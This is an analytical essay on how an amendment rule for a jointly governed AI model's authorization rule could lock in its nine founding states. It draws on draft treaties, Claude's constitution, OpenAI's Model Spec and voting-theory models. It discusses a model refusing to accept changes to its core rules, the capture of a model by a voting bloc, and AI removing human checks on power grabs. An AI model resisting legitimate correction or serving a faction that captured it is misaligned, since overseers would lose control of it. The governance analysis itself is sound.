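# Would a hard-to-amend AI authorization rule lock in the states that founded it?

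## What the rule would do and why its amendment matters

An authorization rule for an AI model makes certain actions depend on the approval of named parties, just as a company account might pay out large sums only on two signatures. Developers can train the model to refuse to act without the approvals, or they can enforce the rule from outside with software and hardware. If several governments build one very capable AI system together, each has reason to fear that another will take it over. Requiring the partners' consent for major actions is one possible safeguard. But membership, populations and alliances change over the decades, so the partners also have to decide how hard the rule should be to amend.

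Suppose that nine founding states set up a joint AI project and receive special rights in its first agreement: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Their model will not take certain actions or accept a change to its core rules unless all nine approve. The list comes from a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The draft treaty does not have the model itself enforce anything, so that part of the example is an addition. As of December 2026, no such rule appears to be in force anywhere.

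Twenty years later, the project might have forty members, several of them more populous than most of the founders, and two founders might have fallen out with the rest. The model in service, a distant descendant of the first, might still take its authorization from the same nine governments. Whether this would happen depends mostly on the amendment rule, which sets the procedure and majority that members need to change the authorization rule, as opposed to using it. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary decisions. It may lead to lock-in, in which an early arrangement persists because those who want to change it cannot.

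### How a rule gets into a model

A model's principal hierarchy is the ordered set of parties whose instructions developers train it to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the hierarchy for Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic. The company comes first, then the businesses that build products on the model, then the users of those products. Trust falls in roughly that order, though users keep some entitlements that no business can override. If these parties conflict over safety, the company's official decision-making processes have the final say. Because the top place belongs to these processes, instructions lose their standing if they come from thieves who have taken the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model) or from employees who bypass the processes. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*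 (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a similar ordering for OpenAI's models, in which the company sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

In the running case, the nine governments would jointly take the company's place. The analogy is limited because a ranking can settle a dispute between a company and its customers, but not one between Japan and Germany if both are at the top. The nine governments would need a voting rule, and neither company has had to write one for rival governments.

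The ranking, like the rest of a model's intended conduct, is first written in prose, in a governing document that states how the model should behave. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are two examples. The developer then turns the document into training material. Claude itself does part of this work, using the constitution to construct synthetic training data (artificial examples for a model to learn from), according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. Training on this material adjusts the model's weights until it tends to behave as the document describes.

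Changing the document that sets out how a model should behave tends to change the model, but doesn't guarantee it. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match their text. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters. A founder that could veto changes to the text but had no say in the training would therefore have a weaker hold on the model than the agreement implied.

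Askell and colleagues mostly prefer to cultivate a model's judgment, but they keep a short list of hard constraints, things the model should never do whatever anyone tells it, such as giving serious help to people who want to build weapons of mass destruction. They think firm rules make most sense where errors are very costly, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. An authorization rule fits that description well, which is a reason for a model to hold to it firmly. They also point out that a model can always satisfy every hard constraint at once by refusing to act. That is reassuring in a safety rule, but when a rule allocates power among states, the model does nothing whenever the nine disagree, which favours whoever likes the existing arrangement.

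Developers can alter a model's weights without its consent, so it is unclear what it means for a model to say it "will not accept" a change. Its refusal matters only if the model does some of the development work, such as writing training data for its replacement, or if some other safeguard keeps any one state from retraining it alone. The refusal is also hard to reconcile with current safety practice. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate principals to correct, retrain or shut down a model, because training may have left it with unnoticed flaws. A nine-state rule is compatible with this only if a legitimate correction requires the approval of all nine states, which would let a single government hold up the repair of a fault.

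### Why every new model reopens the question

When developers replace a model, its rules do not automatically carry over to the successor. Someone has to decide whether to copy the authorization rule into the new model, change it or drop it. Companies make such decisions routinely. Askell and colleagues expect their document to change in important ways and call it "a perpetual work in progress". OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), reorganised its text around five values and updated the chain of command, which explains whose instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI wrote and revised the text itself, so the amendment rule is whatever the company decides.

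Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, treats how and when a constitution will be amended as the first question to ask about it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says the most obvious approach for an international project would be to give the governing board ultimate authority over the AI's constitution, including any change to it. The board would then control the behaviour of both its present systems and those it builds later. On this view, the rule inside the first model matters less than the procedure by which the board approves the second model.

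Much then depends on what happens if the board cannot agree. Suppose that Canada wants to keep the nine-state rule in the next model and the other eight founders want to replace it. If the old rule carries over unless all nine agree to change it, Canada can keep it by refusing to agree, and can do the same with every later model. If the rule lapses unless all nine renew it, Canada has to offer the others something in return for renewing it. Only the default differs between the two cases. A rule that must be decided again for each generation of models is permanent only if those decisions keep going the same way, which qualifies some writers' expectation that AI will make institutions close to permanent.

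### Three vetoes that look alike

A veto is one party's power to block a decision that the others support. In the running case, a founder might hold three separate vetoes, which are easy to discuss as if they were one.

A veto over use lets a founder stop the AI from doing something. For example, Japan could block the release of a new model to the members' armed forces. That veto affects only the one decision, and the other members can ask again next year or change the procedure if Japan keeps refusing. A veto over amendment lets a founder stop a change to the authorization rule itself. If thirty-nine of the forty members want a rotating council to give approvals and Japan refuses, the rule stays as it was, and Japan can still block the next proposal. A veto over admission lets a founder keep newcomers from joining with equal rights. If Brazil applies for the same approval rights as the nine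 and New Zealand objects, Brazil has to stay out or join on lesser terms.

Forethought's draft puts deployment, treaty amendments and the exclusion of willing applicants on a single list of major decisions. This keeps the drafting simple, but the three have very different effects over time. In the forty-member project, the nine founders now make up 22.5 per cent of the membership. If they hold only a veto over use, and two-thirds of all members can amend the rule, an amendment needs twenty-seven votes. The thirty-one other members could therefore redistribute the approval rights without any founder's vote. If each founder can also veto amendments, one founder can block a change that the other thirty-nine members support.

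The veto over admission works less visibly. Suppose that two-thirds of the full members can pass an amendment and no founder can block one alone. If the founders have never let anyone else become a full member, two-thirds means six of the original nine, and the thirty-one others do not count toward it. The vetoes over amendment and admission are therefore what turn an early advantage into a lasting one. A veto over use can be obstructive, even dangerous, but by itself it leaves the members free to remove it.

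The three can overlap. If the rule lists its nine approving governments by name, admitting a tenth on equal terms requires an amendment, so whoever can block amendments can block the admission. If the rule instead refers to the current members of some council, the council can admit a tenth state without changing the rule's wording. A less obvious overlap arises if training a successor model requires approval, which the founders may well want because it is among the most consequential things the project does. Any founder could then use its veto over use to refuse a successor that lacks the old rule, so members who thought they had granted only a veto over use would have granted one over amendment too.

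### Too rigid or too flexible

The case against a rigid rule is that the reasons for choosing its founders can expire. Forethought picked the first five because they already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. It concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI. Chip production can move, though, and intelligence partners can fall out. A rule that outlasts its reasons preserves an allocation of power that people, especially those in states that joined later or never joined, no longer have reason to accept.

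The opposite danger is capture, in which one party or faction gains control of a shared rule and uses it for its own ends. Suppose a bare majority of the forty members can rewrite the authorization rule. Twenty-one of them could form a bloc, remove the other nineteen from the list of approving governments, and have the next model trained to follow the new list. That model would then obey the bloc, without anyone having broken the agreement. The bloc could also amend the rule to make further amendments impossible, which would lock in its control.

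People who seized or entrenched power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials. Askell and colleagues worry that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. A faction that captured the rule would then have fewer people to persuade, as would nine founders holding on to vetoes that everyone else had come to reject.

A clause that blocks one route to capture can also create the conditions for an unjust lock-in. Forethought recommends fixing each country's voting power in advance because a country's population might grow very fast after AGI, whether through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot child-rearers. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then seize power. But Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could end up very disproportionate. The argument is speculative, since nobody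 has observed either outcome. To address the risk of lock-in, Forethought proposes making the whole arrangement interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. This helps only if the members can then agree on something else.

### Why powerful states may insist on a veto

Giving nobody a veto could avoid some of these troubles, but the states the project most needs might then stay out. A country that leads in AI can build alone, and it will compare membership with that alternative. Forethought argues that governing the project as a global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and that pushing hard for it might make any multilateral project less likely. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) therefore proposes, as its core idea, that the United States run the project day to day while the other countries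 get influence over a small number of decisions.

The smaller founders have a different motive. If the United States built AGI without them, they would have little control over it, and Forethought thinks that at worst they would risk total disempowerment. They do have bargaining power at the start. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose lithography machines are essential for making advanced chips, and Forethought lists a threat to withhold such equipment among the ways to get the United States to negotiate. But that leverage lasts only as long as the machines remain indispensable, so a sensible Dutch government would try to trade it, when it signs, for a right that outlasts it. Because a later majority could otherwise abolish a veto over use, the Dutch would want a veto over amendment too. Founding vetoes are worth having at the start because they are hard to remove, which also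 makes them troublesome in the long run.

This reasoning is about a negotiation that has not taken place, and it comes from an organisation that calls its own proposal tentative. States might settle for less. Donald Trump has given at least a hint of how a leading state sees such constraints. When he and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 on a system for AI alerts, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

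Actual arrangements in December 2026 were far from the running case. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the United States and China had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for incidents. But in mid-November, EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Beyond these talks, governments and companies had made voluntary commitments, but no treaty gave a group of states joint authority over a model.

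## Who could block a change under existing texts

No treaty of this kind is in force, so the only relevant texts are drafts and the documents that companies already use to train their models. The most detailed draft is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought in January 2026 and modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat. The running case takes its nine founders from this draft but gives each of them a veto. MacAskill instead distributes votes by equity, roughly as a company does, so a founder's power to block a change depends on how many shares it holds and on who else votes.

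### Votes by shareholding

The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founders get 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, mainly those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. These countries share half of that equally and half in proportion to population. Newcomers can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies may buy too, but only countries vote.

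Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include treaty amendments and constraints on the AI's governing document, such as one that prevents the AI from being loyal to a single country. The members could put an authorization rule in the treaty or in the governing document, and changing it would take two-thirds of the vote either way.

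If every share votes, an amendment needs 66.7 per cent, so opponents can block it with anything over 33.3 per cent. The United States can block any amendment alone. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent of the equity, so they can amend the treaty without anyone else's support. The non-founders together hold 33 per cent, about 0.3 percentage points short of a blocking minority.

The draft does not set individual shares for the eight smaller founders. If they split their 15 points equally, each would have 1.875. Japan alone could not block an amendment, and neither could all eight together. The United States could pass an amendment that all eight opposed if it won 14.7 points from non-founders.

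Newcomers would have even less influence. In the forty-member project, the thirty-one later members would hold an average of 0.74 purchased points each, even if companies had bought nothing. Forethought gives a seat on the governing board only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If shares of investment match shares of equity, at most twenty-two of the thirty-one could have a seat. Population growth would hardly change this, because population affects only five of the hundred points.

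The American advantage is therefore the early advantage most likely to last under this draft. The United States would keep its 52 points even if its economy shrank relative to the others or its allies turned against it. Reallocating the shares would require amending the treaty, which the United States could block.

### When the United States could amend alone

Blocking a change is a weaker power than making one. Forethought wants meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. The treaty provides them if every share is voted, because the United States then needs 14.7 points from others, but some shares may not be voted.

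Company shares carry no votes, and shares that nobody has bought yet presumably don't either. It is unclear whether the 10 per cent reserve does. Forethought says that votes follow equity, which suggests that countries holding reserved shares can vote them. But it also lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and a country can be in good standing without joining, so some countries holding reserved shares may have no vote.

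Suppose the project leaves silent shares out of the count and requires two-thirds of the remaining votes. The United States, with 52 points, would then reach two-thirds alone if all other voters together held 26 points or fewer. If the reserve votes, that happens when companies own at least 22 of the 23 points for sale. If the reserve does not vote, companies need to own only 12, about half of the points for sale. That is quite possible, since Forethought lets companies in partly to raise more capital.

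The United States would also start with enough votes to amend the treaty alone. Before anyone has bought shares, it holds 52 of the 77 points that can vote, or 67.5 per cent. Without the reserve, it holds 52 of 67, or 77.6 per cent. Newcomer governments would have to buy just over 1 point in the first case, and just over 11 in the second, before the United States lost that power. Until then, it could use a single amendment to remove the constraint against loyalty to a single country, or to rewrite the voting shares so that later sales made no difference.

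The project could instead require two-thirds of all equity, counting shares that cannot vote. The United States could then never pass an amendment alone, but the non-voting shares would in effect count as votes against every change. If only the founders' 67 points could vote, an amendment would still need 66.7 points, and any founder could block it by withholding its 1.875 points.

| Shares that can vote | If an amendment needs two-thirds of the available votes | If an amendment needs two-thirds of all equity |
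|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | The US can block alone and needs 14.7 more points to amend | The same |
| 90 points (all except the reserve) | The US can block alone and needs 8 more points to amend | The US can block alone and needs 14.7 more points to amend |
| 77 points (founders and the reserve) | The US can amend alone | The US, or any six smaller founders, can block |
| 67 points (founders only) | The US can amend alone | Any single founder can block |

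*Calculated from the equity shares in the draft treaty, assuming that the eight smaller founders hold equal amounts.*

In the last row, the same shares and the same fraction either let one country decide alone or give all nine a veto, depending on how the count treats shares that cannot vote. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill offered the draft as work in progress and expected many details to be wrong. Negotiators could fix it in a sentence if they noticed it, but the United States would have some reason to leave it alone.

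### What six of nine founders would add

In the main body of Forethought's proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The treaty text in the appendix leaves out the founding-member requirement.

Under the second test, the United States would need five other founders for any amendment, however the project counted the shares. Any four founders could block one, even New Zealand, the Netherlands, Canada and South Korea, with about 7.5 per cent of the equity between them. The test would also prevent the United States from rewriting the treaty alone at the start, when it might otherwise be able to.

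The second test, which requires six founders to support an amendment, also strengthens the founders against everyone who joins later. Suppose that the United States, all thirty-one newcomers and every country with reserved shares want to replace the authorization rule. If companies have bought no shares, these supporters hold 85 per cent of the equity. They would win easily under the treaty text alone, but under the fuller version they would lose if four of the eight other founders objected. The newcomers could not remove the second test by themselves, because removing it is also an amendment and needs six founders.

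Under the second test, a founder's departure could make an amendment easier to block. In the running case, two of the nine founders have fallen out with the rest, and they would need two more to block an amendment. If one of the two left the project and the test became two-thirds of the remaining eight, an amendment would still need six founders, because two-thirds of eight is 5.33, but three could block it instead of four. The draft has no provision for a founder's departure. If the test stayed at six of the original nine, the departed founder would in effect count as a vote against every amendment.

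Newcomers fare better under the admission rules than under the amendment rules. Any government that buys equity and accepts the rules can join unless the members exclude it by a major decision. New Zealand could not exclude Brazil by itself, though it could in the running case. The United States alone could secure Brazil's entry by blocking the exclusion, provided shares were still for sale. But Brazil would join as a non-founder, and its agreement would never count toward the six.

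All of this concerns major decisions, and which decisions count as major is open to dispute. Forethought's list covers constraints on the governing document, which the main proposal calls its fundamental aspects. A simple majority, which the United States would hold, could presumably change the rest of the document. Suppose the authorization rule requires approval for any "deployment" of a model, and an American official proposes a narrower definition of that word. The rule would keep its wording but cover fewer actions. Whether such an edit is fundamental would matter a great deal, and the draft does not say who decides.

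The main proposal also includes physical safeguards. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require six of the nine founders. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. A government without a formal veto might therefore still be able to stop the system. These safeguards are also missing from the appended treaty, so a founder that signed only that text would have no treaty right to them.

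### An interim treaty with no fallback

The interim clause in MacAskill's treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If developers reached AGI in 2032, for example, the members would have until 2037. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

The clause limits how long the members can put off renegotiating, but not how long the founders can keep their advantages. The text does not specify what majority would adopt the definitive arrangements, what happens if the deadline passes without agreement, or who picks the expert committee. If picking the committee is an ordinary decision, the United States makes it and so has some control over when the five years start.

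If the interim treaty continues, the United States could keep its 52 per cent by rejecting every proposal to cut it, much as Canada could keep the nine-state rule in the running case. Under the six-of-nine test, any four founders could protect their own position the same way.

If the treaty lapses, the outcome depends on who physically holds what. The project owns the models and other intellectual property, and someone would have to inherit them. Half the computing power would be on American territory and the other half would be spread among the other founders, while newcomers would have none. The members' promise not to train frontier models outside the project would presumably end as well, which could restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent. Every member would have reason to fear a lapse, but newcomers would have the most reason, and they might accept a bad permanent settlement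 to avoid it.

### A council in which every member has a veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would have states hold back from building AI that far surpasses people, whereas MacAskill wants them to build it together. But it contains something close to an authorization rule. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. The draft has no weighted votes.

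Scher and colleagues have an Executive Council set overall policy. Its first members are the United States and China, and a proposed change fails unless the members reach consensus. Each member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that does the daily work and proposes new thresholds and definitions. Most of MacAskill's founders have no such individual veto over the working rules.

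They defend the small Council as more flexible, since fewer governments have to agree before the rules can change. But they also expect other powerful states to join, and under the consensus rule each new member would have a veto. Expansion would make the Council more representative but less able to act. That would give existing members a respectable reason to keep it small, and they can already invite other governments to join their debates without giving them a vote.

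Enlarging the Council would not by itself give new members the same powers as the United States and China. The article on training specifies inspectors from those two countries, not from Council members in general. If India joined the Council, it could veto a new threshold but could not refuse an individual training run unless that article changed too.

Scher and colleagues make one exception to the consensus rule. If delay would pose a security risk, the director of the technical body can immediately change certain limits, including the thresholds for training runs. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any member can veto that approval. Suppose researchers find a much more efficient training method and the director lowers the threshold for banned training runs from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³. China could not block the reduction during the thirty days, but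 it could then restore the old limit with its veto. Scher and colleagues do not say whether the director could reissue the same change when it lapses.

A veto usually preserves the existing rule, but vetoing updates to the computation threshold might let the ban weaken. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years of deadlock, developers could do with a permitted run what would have taken 81 times as much computation when the states signed. The draft restricts research partly to interrupt this trend. If the restrictions failed, a state that wanted a looser ban could get one by vetoing every update.

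The same could happen to an authorization rule for a joint project. A rule might require the founders' approval before the AI controls more than a hundred military drones. If a single drone later becomes able to do the work of a thousand, a founder that benefits from the old limit can block an amendment to lower it, and can then use far more military power without approval than anyone intended. Blocking amendments therefore doesn't always preserve a rule's original effect.

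MIRI argues for vetoes on the grounds that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. Either could wreck the agreement by leaving, so a formal veto adds less to its power than it might seem. The same reasoning applies to the United States in MacAskill's project, and perhaps to the Netherlands while it remains essential to chipmaking, but not to New Zealand. If founders receive vetoes in exchange for taking part, the other members would be giving New Zealand too much, because they could do without it.

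### Governing documents already in use

Drafts show what their writers would like states to accept. Company governing documents are evidence of how people who train models actually handle amendment, though no rival governments take part in those decisions. A single party can change these documents and often does.

Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's constitution and when to revise it. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the contributors and thank outside reviewers for their comments, but the models and reviewers only advise.

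Claude's constitution nevertheless takes precedence over everything else Anthropic tells the model. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic says that any other training or instruction should be consistent with the document. This precedence doesn't make the document hard to amend. A national constitution usually overrides ordinary laws and is also harder to change than they are, but Anthropic can revise Claude's constitution itself. If an authorization rule had the same status, its founders could be told truthfully that it took precedence over every other instruction and still lose it at the next revision.

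Anthropic has replaced Claude's whole constitution once. It introduced the first in 2023, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, and published the present one in January 2026. Anthropic was using the new text before the public saw it. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, according to Simon Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Askell soon confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. A government that watched only for published amendments would have missed this change, so founders would need a right to inspect the training material.

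They would also need to know which models the rule covers. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Anthropic's mainline, general-access models and note that some specialised models do not fully fit it. For a company, deciding which models to cover is an ordinary product decision. In a joint project, one member might propose a special model for its armed forces and argue, without having to amend the general rule, that it was never meant to cover that model.

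OpenAI involves more people in changing its Model Spec. Any employee can propose an edit, and a broad group including research, product, safety, policy and legal staff approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI specifies no majority for approval, though it says real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. That is encouraging for drafting a shared rule, but colleagues at one company have a common management to appeal to and a common interest in the company's success, which nine governments would not have.

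Outsiders can influence the Spec without voting on it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with the Spec, and adopted some changes where the two disagreed. OpenAI chose which changes to adopt. Newcomers to a joint project might be consulted similarly, which could improve the rule but would not let them overcome a founder's refusal.

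OpenAI revised the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* record updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and it published the latest version on 29 October 2026. Some revisions were small, such as clearer wording about false premises, but others affected who has authority over what. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level of instructions "Root" and placed it above the "System" level, which had previously been its equal. The founders of a joint project would not consider an equivalent change to their own ranking routine.

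Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 revision moved the principle on controlling an AI agent's side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. He regrets the change, though according to a Claude model he consulted, it made no practical difference. An authorization rule could likewise be moved, with its text intact, to a level where one member's instructions could override it. An amendment rule would therefore have to protect the authorization rule's rank as well as its wording.

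OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also sets out "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights that the company promises to uphold in its own conduct, and Mowshowitz found them unchanged in the latest version. This is some evidence that a company can keep its central promises stable while it rewrites much else, but it covers only one year, and OpenAI faced no rival demanding the red lines' removal.

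An approved amendment does not reach all models at once. When OpenAI announced the retirement of its o3 model from ChatGPT in May 2026, it gave users another ninety days with the model and left software developers' access unchanged. If a joint project did the same, a model trained on the old authorization rule could keep working beside one trained on the new rule, and the two might require approval from different governments for the same action. An amendment would therefore need a date for withdrawing the older models, and a member that had lost the vote could try to delay that date.

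### The case for keeping them easy to amend

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should not yet make its constitution difficult to amend. He attributes the power of the United States Constitution partly to people's respect for it and partly to the difficulty of changing it, but he considers Claude's constitution a second draft at best. Making it hard to amend now would entrench whatever mistakes it contains. Its lead writers give him some support, since they expect parts of their current thinking to look misguided later, perhaps even deeply wrong.

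This argument is strong for a document that tries to describe good character and judgment for a new kind of system. Nobody has much experience writing one, and OpenAI's frequent revisions suggest how quickly a text can fall behind the models. An authorization rule for a joint project would also be a first attempt, and its drafters would be guessing which actions matter most and which governments should approve them.

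But an easily amended document is only as reliable as the party that can amend it. People who use Claude have to trust Anthropic anyway. The Dutch government would join a joint project to avoid having to trust the American government in that way, and a rule that Washington could revise at will would give it little protection. Mowshowitz's argument therefore favours keeping the entrenched part small rather than having none. The founders could make it hard to change who approves the gravest actions, and leave the definitions, technical thresholds and the rest of the governing document to an easier procedure. Forethought draws roughly this line by treating only constraints on the document as major decisions. The line is hard to maintain because people can weaken an entrenched rule by editing the definitions it depends on, as in the earlier example of a narrower "deployment".

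OpenAI relies on a milder safeguard. It argues that published rules restrain change because anyone who wants a different rule has to change the text openly. It also wants the Spec to evolve without becoming an unstable target. Publication can deter a quiet rewrite and give the losing side a text to cite, but it would not stop a majority willing to change the rule openly.

### Changes that bypass the amendment rule

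Governments will probably try to rewrite a model's governing document whether or not it gives them a vote. The document shapes what the model will do for soldiers, officials and many citizens, and a government that dislikes the result has legal powers that ordinary critics lack.

Legislation is the simplest way to change what a rule forbids without amending it. Under OpenAI's firmest rules, its models must not act in ways that break the law, and Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version puts more emphasis on applicable law at the root level. When a legislature changes the law, it changes what those rules forbid, even if OpenAI edits nothing. A joint project would have to decide whose law counts. If it chose the host country's law, that country's legislature could change what the project's rules forbid on its own.

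A government can also use its power as a customer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September 2026, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

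MacAskill's project would face similar pressure. It would hire one or more companies to develop the AI (his examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and half of the computing power would be in the United States. If Congress ordered an American contractor to train a model without the authorization rule, the contractor would have to choose between obeying domestic law and following the treaty organisation's instructions. The other founders could call this a breach of the treaty. But Forethought lists enforcing the project's agreements as a major decision, and if all shares were voted, the United States could use its 52 per cent to block enforcement against itself.

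## What formal models say about choosing an amendment rule

Amendment rules in existing texts range from a decision by one company, to a two-thirds vote, to a consensus that any member can block. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have modelled which rules a group would keep if it could vote to change them, and how each rule balances the risk of deadlock against the risk of capture. They were studying legislatures, committees and rival states, so their results apply to an AI authorization rule only where its members and votes resemble those in the models.

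### Constitutions that survive their own rules

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, define a constitution as a pair of voting rules (s, S). An ordinary change needs s votes out of n, and a change to s needs S votes. The constitution is self-stable if no alternative to s has the support of S or more members. The running case is (9, 9), because all nine founders must approve any action and any amendment.

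Members choose the threshold s before they know which issues will come up. Member i has a fixed probability pᵢ of favouring change on any issue, independently of the other members, and cares only about getting the outcome it wants. If it would probably be among the supporters when exactly k members favour a change, it wants k votes to be enough. Its ideal threshold is the smallest such k, and it likes other thresholds less the further they lie above or below that ideal.

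If all members have the same probability p of favouring a change, each is more likely to be on the larger side of a vote than the smaller one, so everyone wants a simple majority. Barberà and Jackson prove that when n is odd, and the group uses the same threshold for ordinary decisions and for changing the threshold, a simple majority is the only threshold the group would not vote to replace. This holds whether p is high or low, so nine governments that each have a 1 per cent chance of favouring any given change would still choose a threshold of five votes. A member wants a higher threshold only if it expects to be more cautious than the others.

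In their ten-member example, four cautious members each favour a change with probability 0.01, and six eager members each favour it with probability 0.99. If three members favour the change, all three are almost certainly eager, and each eager member has a slightly less than even chance of being one of them. If four favour it, that chance rises to nearly two in three, so eager members want a threshold of four. By the same reasoning, cautious members want a threshold of eight.

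Suppose the group uses one threshold for everything. At five or six, the six eager members have enough votes to lower it to four. At four, the minority of four cautious members has enough votes to raise it to eight, and the eager majority then cannot lower it. Only thresholds of seven and eight are stable.

With a separate amendment threshold, the outcome depends on whether either camp can reach it alone.

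| Votes needed to amend | Thresholds for ordinary decisions that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | None |
| 5 or 6 | 4 |
| 7 to 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 |

*Calculated from Barberà and Jackson's ten-member example.*

When amendments need seven votes or more, neither camp can amend alone, so the group keeps whichever threshold between four and eight it started with.

Until 2000, school bonds in California needed approval from two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 per cent of voters lowered the threshold to 55 per cent. A founder's veto over use would be just as vulnerable if five of the nine could amend it.

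Some groups have no self-stable single threshold. Suppose that three members of a five-member group want a threshold of two, one wants three and one wants four. At two, the members who want three and four can raise it to three, and at three, the other three members can lower it to two. But every group has a self-stable constitution if it sets separate thresholds for ordinary decisions and amendments. A simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments is always self-stable, because at least one member will object to raising the ordinary threshold and at least one to lowering it. For nine founders this is (5, 9), which would survive any change in what the nine want. The median member's ideal threshold for ordinary decisions is also self-stable with any amendment threshold of at least a majority, but the founders would have to tailor it to their present preferences, and it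 could fail when those changed.

### Why stability is no proof of legitimacy

If amendments need unanimity, a threshold survives very easily, because it is replaced only if every member prefers the same alternative. Suppose eight founders each favour any given change with probability 0.99 and New Zealand favours it with probability 0.01. The eight want a threshold of five. New Zealand wants nine, because when exactly eight governments favour a change, New Zealand is almost certainly the one opposed. The constitution (9, 9), which requires nine votes for both ordinary decisions and amendments, is self-stable, although eight of the nine members would like to replace it and would do so if amendments needed only eight votes.

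Self-stability therefore shows only that those with votes cannot agree, under the existing rule, to replace it. It does not cover anyone without a vote, such as the thirty-one later members in the running case or their citizens. Barberà and Jackson say they are working out which constitutions can last, not ranking them. A founder would be misusing the idea if it cited the long survival of its veto as evidence that others accepted it.

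### When members can strike each other off the list

Barberà and Jackson also assume that every vote counts equally, before and after an amendment. That assumption is likely to fail for an authorization rule that lists its approvers by name, because members could propose to remove some names.

Suppose the nine founders decide everything by simple majority, and each is equally likely to be for or against any proposal. Each then gets its way 63.7 per cent of the time. If five of them remove the other four and decide by majority among themselves, each of the five gets its way 68.8 per cent of the time. Three of the five can then remove the other two and reach 75 per cent. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) proves more generally that, for members like these, only a dictatorship is sure to survive if indifferent members might vote either way.

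Requiring unanimity for everything would not prevent these removals if the founders were short-sighted. Under unanimity, each founder would get its way only 50.2 per cent of the time, so all nine would vote for majority rule, and the removals could begin. Founders who looked further ahead might refuse to switch to majority rule, a possibility that Gafni also models. They could also lower the threshold for ordinary decisions but keep unanimity for changes to the list, since no founder would vote to remove itself.

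Gafni doubts that such a separation holds in practice. Unless its drafters are careful, an ordinary voting rule also covers budgets, appointments and emergencies, and whoever controls those can leave the amendment rule with no practical effect. In a joint AI project, five founders might keep the authorization rule unchanged but fund a new model outside its scope and deny the old model computing power. The draft treaty's weighted votes would give the United States alone such control over ordinary decisions.

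Unequal votes don't generally make a rule more durable. Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, found that only a few weighted rules, of a very particular form, are self-stable. Gafni reaches the same class of rules in a different way. If indifferent members vote for the status quo, a weighted rule survives every shared expectation about future decisions only if every winning group that needs all its members has just one or two of them.

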